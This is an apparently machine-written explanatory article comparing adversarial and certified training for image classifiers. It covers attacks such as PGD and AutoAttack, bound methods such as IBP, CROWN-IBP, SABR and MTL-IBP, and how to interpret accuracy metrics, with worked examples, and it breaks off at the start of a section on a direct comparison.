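# Certified and adversarial training compared: standard accuracy, robust accuracy and fairness

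## What do adversarial and certified training do, and what do their scores measure?

Adversarial training and certified training both teach an image classifier to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the image. They respond to the discovery in the early 2010s that a neural network with excellent accuracy on ordinary images can fail on a copy altered too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training runs an attack during training and trains the network on the resulting images. It tends to produce accurate classifiers but does not prove that they would withstand a better attack. Certified training uses a mathematical bound on the worst that any attacker could do, so that a program can afterwards prove, image by image, that no permitted change alters the answer. This usually makes the network less accurate. How large the loss of accuracy appears depends a good deal on what is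 measured, and researchers on the two sides report different quantities under similar names.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that is close to an original but that the classifier labels differently. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, write the condition as d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where f is the classifier, d is a measure of distance and ε is a small number. Their survey includes the well-known example of a panda photograph that a network labels a gibbon after faint noise is added. It also shows a stop sign with a few stickers, which people can still read easily but which can mislead a deep network. Research on certified training deals mostly with faint noise, because a distance measure describes it well.

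The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. The meaning of a budget depends on the norm used to measure the change, which here is either l-infinity or l2. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every colour value at once by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker move one colour value by 36 steps if all the others stay fixed, or move all 3,072 values of a small colour image (32 by 32 pixels, three colours) by about 0.65 of a step each.

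Researchers normally assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. Real attackers often know less, as Anderson and colleagues concede, but a defender preparing for the worst case has to plan for a white-box attacker.

### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's output on image x departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

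$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here D is the distribution of labelled images, S is the threat model and δ is the change to the image. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the trainer picks the weights that give the lowest average loss under those changes. If the resulting value is close to zero, almost no permitted change fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. Earlier work usually defended against a list of known attacks.

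The inner maximum is hard to compute. Most of the networks in this literature consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged (on) and turn a negative one into zero (off). If the pattern of on and off units were fixed, the network would be a linear function, which is easy to maximise over a box. But the permitted changes to the input can switch units on or off, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) supplied a missing step in that proof (a counterexample must also have a short description) and extended the result to very simple networks.

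Even an approximate answer is hard to compute in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The naive method is to list all the regions on which the network is linear. The number of regions can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers, n units per layer and d input values, and d is 3,072 for a small colour image. Froese and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no method does essentially better in general.

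These are worst-case results, though, and a particular network can be far easier to check than the worst one of its size. Katz and colleagues also proved properties of networks with 300 ReLU units, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, at a time when dedicated tools could handle 10 to 20 hidden units. Certified training relies on this difference between networks and aims to produce ones that are easy to check.

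### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

An attack searches for a high value rather than the exact maximum. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows under an l-infinity budget.

1. Start from a random point inside the box of permitted images.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
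3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the box back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

For example, if a colour value is 120 and the budget is 8, the value may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125, the step is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 127, then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. All the other values in the image go through the same procedure in parallel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a related method that needs less computation, takes a single step of the full size ε.

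To test how well PGD finds high-loss points, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

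For each batch of images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network and updates the weights on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD is not guaranteed to find the exact maximum, so the case for the method is that the adversarial loss falls steadily in practice. On the CIFAR-10 image set, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale).

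Training only on the one-step FGSM attack saves computation but risks catastrophic overfitting. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes this failure, in which a network still resists FGSM but its accuracy under PGD falls to about 0%.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Very small networks could learn to classify clean images, but when trained against PGD they ended up giving every image the same label.

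### Why AutoAttack became the usual test

With the same weights, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on both the network and the attack, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero in computer arithmetic when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions but can leave PGD with no gradient to follow.

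The proposed remedy, AutoAttack, is a package of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

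Using several attacks exposes weaknesses that a single attack can miss. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% against the other version. Across 49 models, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13. Accuracy fell much less for standard adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

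Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench covers more than 120 defences and lists each one's AutoAttack accuracy next to its best known accuracy, since the two can differ.

### Certified training in brief

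Certified training replaces the attack with a provable upper bound on the inner maximum and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. If the bound for an image is low enough to guarantee the correct label under every permitted change, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image, including attacks not yet invented.

Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimizes an upper bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, state that the loss an attack finds is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the loss computed from the certified bound. Many recent certified methods train on a mixture of the attack loss and the bound loss.

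### Four accuracies and their order

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack, such as AutoAttack. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved this. For one network, one test set and one threat model, they always stand in the same order:

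$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{attacked} \;\le\; \text{standard}$$

The reason lies in which images each figure counts. A sound verifier never certifies an image if some permitted change would make the network misclassify it, so every certified image is robust. By definition, a robust image survives every permitted attack, including the one used in the test. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so an image that the network misclassifies from the start cannot count as surviving.

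People care about robust accuracy but can rarely compute it. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier would determine whether the model is robust on each image. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that complete verifiers need exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete ones use a polynomial-time relaxation and leave some true statements unproved. In practice, researchers set a time limit and count an image as not certified if the verifier runs out of time.

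Suppose a network correctly classifies 800 of the 1,000 images in a test set. It still classifies 500 of them correctly under attack, and a verifier certifies 400. Standard accuracy is then 80%, attacked accuracy 50% and certified accuracy 40%. Robust accuracy lies between 40% and 50%, because the attack has shown that 300 of the 800 images are vulnerable and the verifier has shown that 400 are safe. The remaining 100 are unresolved. A better attack might break some of them, and a verifier given more time might certify some. Either would narrow the range without any change to the network.

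Published papers do not follow this naming scheme. Croce and Hein call their AutoAttack result "robust test accuracy", although it is an attacked accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, define "adversarial accuracy" as the share of truly robust images, then estimate it with attacks. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, measure "robust error" with AutoAttack and warn that the true error may be substantially higher.

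### Comparing a proof with a failed attack

Attacked accuracy is an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. The difference between the best attacked accuracy in a paper on adversarial training and the best certified accuracy in a paper on certified training may therefore come partly from the different networks and partly from the different measures. Subtracting one figure from the other cannot separate these two effects, so the difference does not measure how much accuracy is given up for a guarantee.

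Mao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show how much a robustness score can depend on how it is measured. A network trained with PGD had an attacked accuracy of 72.41% and a certified accuracy of about 0%, because the verifier failed on each of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. These figures alone place the network's robust accuracy between roughly 0% and 72%. The true value is probably much nearer 72%, since AutoAttack only slightly lowered the scores of standard adversarial training, but this is an unproven judgement from experience. A network trained purely on bounds, using interval bound propagation, had a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an attacked accuracy of 56.10%, so its robust accuracy is known to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

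A fair comparison tests both networks with the same method. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use AutoAttack on both, which measures how well each network resists the attacks now available. Running one verifier on both would instead show which network's robustness can be guaranteed, and adversarially trained networks mostly fail that test, however robust they are. A shared attack can overstate the robust accuracy of the bound-trained network above by at most 0.11 points, but there is no useful limit on how much it can overstate that of the PGD-trained one. If the attack favours either side, it is therefore likely to favour adversarial training.

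Comparing one network's certified accuracy with another's attacked accuracy proves which is more robust only when the certified accuracy is higher, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacked accuracy is an upper bound. On the digit images of MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein tested a network trained for certificates whose certified accuracy was 93.32%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an attacked accuracy of 88.50%. The certified network is therefore the more robust of the two on that test set, and no future attack can reverse the order. Usually the attacked accuracy is higher, which does not by itself show which network is more robust.

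### The datasets and their usual budgets

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of small images. MNIST has greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels and is by far the hardest. The table gives the l-infinity budgets in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, the standard accuracy of their seven-layer network after ordinary training, and the l2 budgets that De Bartolomeis and colleagues chose for their main comparison. All budgets are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

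| Dataset | Usual l-infinity budgets | l2 budget in the main comparison | Standard accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.75 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 36/255 | 91.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 5/255 | 47.96% |

These l-infinity settings have barely changed. Melis and colleagues used the same ones in June 2026, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares methods at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet and a downscaled version of ImageNet.

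The budgets are not equally severe. A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is almost ten times 8/255, but networks can still be robust to it because the digits are nearly black and white. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. Research on adversarial training tends to use larger l2 budgets than research on certified training. Croce and Hein tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 0.5, about three and a half times the 36/255 in the table. De Bartolomeis and colleagues kept their l2 budgets small because networks from certified training had only trivial accuracy at larger ones.

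## How is a network trained on a bound instead of an attack?

Even a long attack can miss the worst permitted change to an image. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* for a small network, a handwritten eight and a budget of 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no permitted image that fooled the network, but an exhaustive search found one that the network labels a two. The bound used in certified training covers such images too. Training has to compute it for every image on every pass through the training set, so the calculation must be fast, even if that makes the bound looser.

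### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an image of two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4), and a budget of 0.1. The attacker may choose any x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and any x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. The network has two hidden ReLU units and chooses between two classes. It gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the margin is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other:

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 0.5$$

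The network is right whenever the margin is positive. On the clean image the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3. The image is robust if the margin stays positive over the whole box of permitted images.

Both units are on at the clean image, so the margin nearby is 2x₂ − 0.5, which doesn't depend on x₁. One FGSM step lowers x₂ to 0.3 and the margin to 0.1. The network still classifies the image correctly, but the attack doesn't rule out a lower margin elsewhere in the box.

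### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Each interval has a centre μ and a radius r. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, the new centre and radius are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The signs drop out because an attacker who wants to raise a unit's input will push a pixel up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative, so all the effects add. The ReLU step is simpler. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so IBP applies the ReLU to the two ends of the interval.

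In the example, the first unit receives x₁ + x₂, with centre 0.9 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so its input lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The second receives x₁ − x₂, with centre 0.1 and the same radius, so its input lies between −0.1 and 0.3. After the ReLU, the intervals are 0.7 to 1.1 and 0 to 0.3. The smallest margin these intervals allow is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1. Because this margin is negative, IBP cannot prove that the image is robust.

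No permitted image has a margin of −0.1. The first unit falls to 0.7 only if x₁ is 0.4, and the second rises to 0.3 only if x₁ is 0.6. x₁ cannot have both values at once, but the intervals contain no information about which pixels the two units share.

A deeper network repeats the same steps. With l and u for the lower and upper limits, IBP starts from l₀ = x − ε and u₀ = x + ε and computes, for each hidden layer k,

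$$\mu_k = W_k\,\frac{u_{k-1}+l_{k-1}}{2} + b_k, \qquad r_k = |W_k|\,\frac{u_{k-1}-l_{k-1}}{2}$$

$$l_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_k - r_k), \qquad u_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_k + r_k)$$

One could bound each logit separately at the end and then subtract, but this adds avoidable looseness. Suppose the correct class has logit 2h and the other has logit h, where h is a hidden value between 0.2 and 1. Separate intervals give a smallest margin of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, although the margin is simply h and never falls below 0.2. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the last linear layer and bound the differences directly. With W̃ and b̃ for the merged weights and bias, and l and u for the limits after the last hidden layer, the lower bounds on the margins are

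$$\underline{z} = \tilde{W}\,\frac{u+l}{2} - |\tilde{W}|\,\frac{u-l}{2} + \tilde{b}$$

In the two-pixel example, W̃ is (1, −1), the centres are 0.9 and 0.15, and the radii are 0.2 and 0.15. The formula gives 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.1, as before.

This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

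### From the bound to a loss

With several classes there is one margin for each wrong class. The cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on these margins and falls as any of them rises. Putting the lower bounds in place of the true margins therefore gives a loss at least as high as the worst that any attack can cause:

$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x,y) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-\underline{z}_i}\Big) \;\ge\; \max_{x'} L(x', y)$$

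Here y is the correct class, i runs over the wrong ones, and x′ ranges over the permitted images. With two classes, this is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)). In the example, the clean margin of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.554, the attacked margin of 0.1 gives 0.644, and the IBP bound of −0.1 gives 0.744. Adversarial training would adjust the weights to reduce the loss of 0.644, and IBP training would reduce the loss of 0.744.

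The bound is computed from the weights by ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can optimise it like any other loss. It can lower the loss by raising the centre of the margin or shrinking the radius. Shrinking the radius also tends to tighten the bound, so IBP is fairly accurate for networks trained on it. Gowal and colleagues checked their trained CIFAR-10 networks with IBP alone and with a much slower exact solver, limited to ten minutes per image. At 8/255, IBP certified 31.56% of test images and the solver 32.04%. At 2/255, the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%, so IBP missed more of the robust images there.

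Their training loss also includes the ordinary loss on the clean image:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\mathrm{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, usually to ½, which keeps more standard accuracy than training on the bound alone.

### Unstable neurons and the linear relaxation

A tighter bound requires tracking how the hidden neurons depend on the pixels. De Bartolomeis and colleagues call a neuron active if the lower limit on its input is at least zero, inactive if the upper limit is at most zero, and unstable if zero lies between the limits. Active and inactive neurons are easy to track because, unlike unstable ones, they are linear over the whole box.

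In the example, the first unit is active, with limits 0.7 and 1.1, and the second is unstable, with limits −0.1 and 0.3. Whether a unit is unstable depends on the image, the budget and the method used to compute the limits. With a budget of 0.04, the second unit's limits would be 0.02 and 0.18, so it would be active.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replace each unstable ReLU with a triangle. If the input v lies between l and u, the output z may take any value that satisfies

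$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}$$

The first two conditions keep z on or above the ReLU's graph. The third keeps it on or below the straight line that joins the graph's end points at v = l and v = u. For the second unit in the example, with l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, the third condition is z ≤ 0.75v + 0.075.

The second unit counts against the margin, so the worst case uses the upper line. Substituting it into the margin, with v = x₁ − x₂, gives

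$$m \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2) - 0.075 - 0.5 \;=\; 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.575$$

Both coefficients are positive, so the bound is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.05. Because this is positive, it proves the image robust. The bound is lower than the true margin at that point, 0.1, because the triangle allows the second unit to output 0.15 when its actual output is 0.1.

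The linear relaxation is loose only at unstable neurons, whereas IBP can be loose even when there are none. If the budget were 0.04, both units would be active and the linear bound would be exact, at 0.22. IBP would give 0.14 because it would still let x₁ take two values at once.

### COAP and CROWN-IBP

The outputs that a network can produce from the permitted images form a complicated shape, which Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope. Replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle gives a larger, convex shape around it, called the convex outer adversarial polytope (COAP). Finding the smallest margin in the convex shape is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. But the program has a variable for every unit in the network, and training would have to solve it for every image and every wrong class.

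COAP uses duality to avoid the solver. Every linear program has a dual program, and any allowed solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum, though not always the best one. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has almost the same form as the backward pass that computes gradients. The pass starts from the margin and works back to the pixels. COAP leaves the coefficient unchanged at an active unit, sets it to zero at an inactive one, and multiplies it by u/(u − l) at an unstable one.

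In the example, the coefficients on the two hidden units are 1 and −1. The first unit is active, so its coefficient stays 1. The second is unstable, so its coefficient is multiplied by u/(u − l) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and becomes −0.75. The pixel coefficients are then 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for x₁ and 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 for x₂, the same as before. The linear function equals 0.25 at the clean image, and the attacker can lower it by the budget times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which again gives 0.05.

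With the fixed factor u/(u − l), the pass takes little compute, but the bound is somewhat looser. For a unit whose output increases the margin, the factor replaces the two lower edges of the triangle with a single sloping line through zero.

Most of the computation goes into finding the limits l and u for every hidden unit. COAP finds them layer by layer with the same dual method, which takes a pass through the network for every pixel and another for every unstable unit. Training a modest MNIST network took about five hours, between two and three orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary training. At a budget of 0.1, the COAP bound certified none of the test images for an ordinarily trained MNIST network, compared with 94.18% for one that Wong and Kolter had trained to reduce the bound.

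CROWN-IBP is a compromise between the two. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes it as using IBP, which takes little compute, for the limits on the hidden units, and a linear relaxation called CROWN only to bound the final output. Because the two-pixel network has a single hidden layer, IBP's limits on the inputs to its units are exact, so CROWN-IBP also gives 0.05. In a deeper network, the IBP limits become looser with each layer, which loosens the final bound.

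CROWN-IBP does not use the tighter bound throughout training. Its loss uses a mixture,

$$\underline{z} = (1-\beta)\,\underline{z}_{\mathrm{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{z}_{\mathrm{CROWN\text{-}IBP}}$$

with β falling from 1 to 0. For the example the bound would go from 0.05 through −0.025 at the halfway point to −0.1. Ending on the looser bound seems backwards, but loose bounds often train better networks because the resulting losses are easier to minimise. The original method also had to compute a linear bound for every class. According to Mao and colleagues, a later refinement called loss fusion bounds the final loss directly and removes this factor, without which CROWN-IBP could not handle the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

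### Why the budget starts at zero

When the budget ε is zero, the intervals have zero width and the IBP loss is the ordinary loss. In the example, the bound is 0.3 − 4ε and the true worst margin is 0.3 − 2ε, so IBP can prove robustness only for budgets below 0.075, although the network is robust for all budgets below 0.15. If training starts with a small budget, the bound is close to the true worst margin, and the trainer can correct the weights after each small increase.

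Starting at the full budget works much less well in a deep network, because every linear layer can widen the intervals. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter all over the image) widened them 10 to 100 times. ReLU layers roughly halve the width at the start of training. For example, six linear layers that each widen the intervals tenfold, with a halving after each, would multiply the width by 5⁶, or more than 15,000. The first bounds would then be too loose for the loss to contain much information about robustness. De Palma and colleagues, in their work on catastrophic overfitting, report that the IBP loss of an 18-layer network exploded at the start, and that pure IBP training could not be used directly with the short schedules common in adversarial training.

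Certified training therefore usually has two preparatory phases. The network first trains on clean images for a short warm-up, which some methods omit. The budget then rises gradually from zero to its target during a ramp-up, and training continues at the full budget. (Mao and colleagues call the ramp-up the warm-up.) When Gowal and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, they found the gradual rise necessary. They also found that training with a larger budget than the test budget could help. Their best network for MNIST at a test budget of 0.1 had trained at 0.2.

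The original IBP method needed hundreds of epochs of ramp-up, as Kaulen and colleagues recount. Later work shortened the ramp-up by using other ways to control the width of the intervals. The initial weights are now scaled so that the bounds grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, a penalty in the loss controls how many units are on or off, and a normalisation step before each ReLU keeps the inputs in a stable range. Mao and colleagues use these measures for every IBP-based method in their benchmark.

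### Splitting the unstable neurons

After training, a complete verifier can spend far more time on each image than the training loop could. It usually uses branch and bound, which picks an unstable neuron and treats its on and off states as separate cases. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation.

The example has one unstable neuron, so there are two cases.

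- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, the second unit outputs x₁ − x₂, and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5. Its minimum is at x₂ = 0.3 and equals 0.1.
- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or less, the second unit outputs zero, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Since x₁ is at least 0.4 and x₂ must be at least as large as x₁, the minimum is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

The exact worst margin is the smaller of the two, 0.1. The FGSM step found the same value, and there is now a proof that no permitted image has a smaller margin.

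A verifier would not have needed the split here, because the linear bound of 0.05 had already proved the image robust. If the constant in the network were 0.57 instead of 0.5, the linear bound would be −0.02, which proves nothing, but the two cases would give bounds of 0.03 and 0.23, which prove the image robust. Splitting with IBP alone would not have been enough, even with the original constant of 0.5. In the case where the second unit is on, its interval still runs from 0 to 0.3 and the first unit's from 0.7 to 1.1, so IBP's bound stays at −0.1.

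When many neurons are unstable, the verifier repeats the procedure. It closes a case as soon as the lower bound on the margin is positive, and splits the case again on another neuron if the bound is negative. Attacks run at the same time, and if one finds a misclassified image, the search ends because the network is not robust around the original image. The number of cases can grow exponentially, although good bounds close most of them early. Kaulen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, even after years of faster verifiers, the hard cases often still need more computation than a reasonable budget allows. A network with few unstable neurons is much easier to verify, and Müller and colleagues found few unstable neurons in networks from certified training.

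### SABR, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP

A network must be simple enough for its verifier to prove it robust. Complete verifiers can handle networks that are too complex for IBP, so using one for the final proof lets training constrain the interval bounds less. Hybrid losses loosen this constraint by combining an attack with IBP.

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small box around an attack point instead of the whole permitted box. The small box has radius λε, where the researcher chooses λ between 0 and 1. PGD finds a high-loss point, and SABR moves it inwards just far enough for the small box to fit inside the permitted one.

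With λ = 0.5 in the example, the small box has radius 0.05. The attack point (0.5, 0.3) lies on the edge of the permitted box, so SABR moves the center to (0.5, 0.35) to keep the small box inside. The small box then runs from 0.45 to 0.55 in x₁ and from 0.3 to 0.4 in x₂. IBP bounds the first unit between 0.75 and 0.95 and the second between 0.05 and 0.25, so the bound on the margin is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0. The logistic loss is 0.693, between the attack loss of 0.644 and the full IBP loss of 0.744. In general, the bound is 0.1 − 0.2λ, which falls linearly from the attack's margin at λ = 0 to IBP's at λ = 1.

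In real networks, shrinking the box can reduce looseness more than proportionally. Most units in a trained network are off, and a small box leaves them off. A unit whose input is centred on −0.2 outputs zero if the radius is 0.1. With a radius of 0.4, its output ranges from 0 to 0.2 and adds to the looseness in later layers. Müller and colleagues proved that when negative centres are more common than positive ones, the average output radius of a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the input radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, even the small box regularises the network too strongly, so SABR also shrinks the intervals after each ReLU by a constant factor.

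De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed simpler hybrids that leave the box alone and mix the two losses. Let L_adv be the loss at the attack point and α a weight between 0 and 1. MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, takes a weighted sum, and Exp-IBP takes a weighted product:

$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

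$$L_{\mathrm{Exp}} = L_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\mathrm{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, the MTL-IBP loss on the example is 0.5 × 0.644 + 0.5 × 0.744 = 0.694. The Exp-IBP loss is the square root of the product of the same two losses, which is 0.693 when computed from their unrounded values. For the same α, the Exp-IBP loss is never larger than the MTL-IBP loss.

A hybrid loss can fall below the worst-case loss if the attack misses the worst point and α or λ is small, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound. The final certificates are still valid, because the verifier checks the finished network and its proofs do not depend on how that network was trained.

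### What the weight does

At α = 0 all three losses equal the adversarial training loss, and at α = 1 they equal the IBP loss (SABR uses λ in place of α). Between these values, the losses rise continuously as α increases. De Palma and colleagues call losses with these properties expressive, and argue that being able to choose any point in this range matters more than the particular way of mixing.

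The same α can still have different effects in different methods. The two losses in the example are nearly equal, but in a large network the IBP loss can be many times the attack loss. The table shows the mixed losses for an attack loss of 1 and an IBP loss of 100.

| Weight α | MTL-IBP loss | Exp-IBP loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 10.0 |

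A weight of 1% is enough for the IBP term to make up half of the MTL-IBP loss, whereas Exp-IBP needs a much larger weight to move as far from the attack loss. This difference mattered when De Palma and colleagues trained the 18-layer network with each loss in 2024, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and without a ramp-up. IBP could certify almost no images at any weight they tried with MTL-IBP, but it certified almost 20% with Exp-IBP. The two losses behave much alike on the shallower seven-layer network usual in certified training, when a ramp-up keeps the intervals narrow.

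In the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, raising the weight α lowered standard accuracy and generally increased the accuracy that IBP alone could certify. Under branch and bound, certified accuracy could rise and then fall. This is probably because a low weight leaves the network too hard to verify in the time allowed, while a high weight causes so many errors on clean images that fewer are left to certify.

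The best weight α depends on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best balance between standard and certified accuracy with α between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP and near 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, the best α was around 0.5 for both methods. Branch and bound is less effective at the larger budget, so training has to do more to make the network easy to verify.

A weight that brings the hybrid loss closer to the true worst-case loss does not always give a better network, although earlier work had assumed it does. De Palma and colleagues tested this assumption for MTL-IBP, SABR and a third mixture, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per margin to estimate the true loss. The networks with the lowest sum of standard loss and branch-and-bound loss had often trained on a clearly inaccurate hybrid loss, which was too high at 2/255 and, relative to this estimate, too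 low at 8/255. Researchers therefore have to find the weight by trial, and a method's reported accuracy depends partly on how thoroughly they searched.

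## How large were the gaps when the two were compared directly?

The papers that introduced the main certified methods compared them with one another and mostly left out adversarial training. In 2023, De Bartolomeis and colleagues made what they describe as the first systematic comparison of the two. Certified training usually gave a less accurate network than adversarial training, and usually a less robust one. An earlier version of the work, *Certified defences hurt generalisation*, claimed that fairness was usually worse too. The gaps varied greatly with the dataset and the norm, and were partly due to how the researchers trained the networks.

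### The set-up

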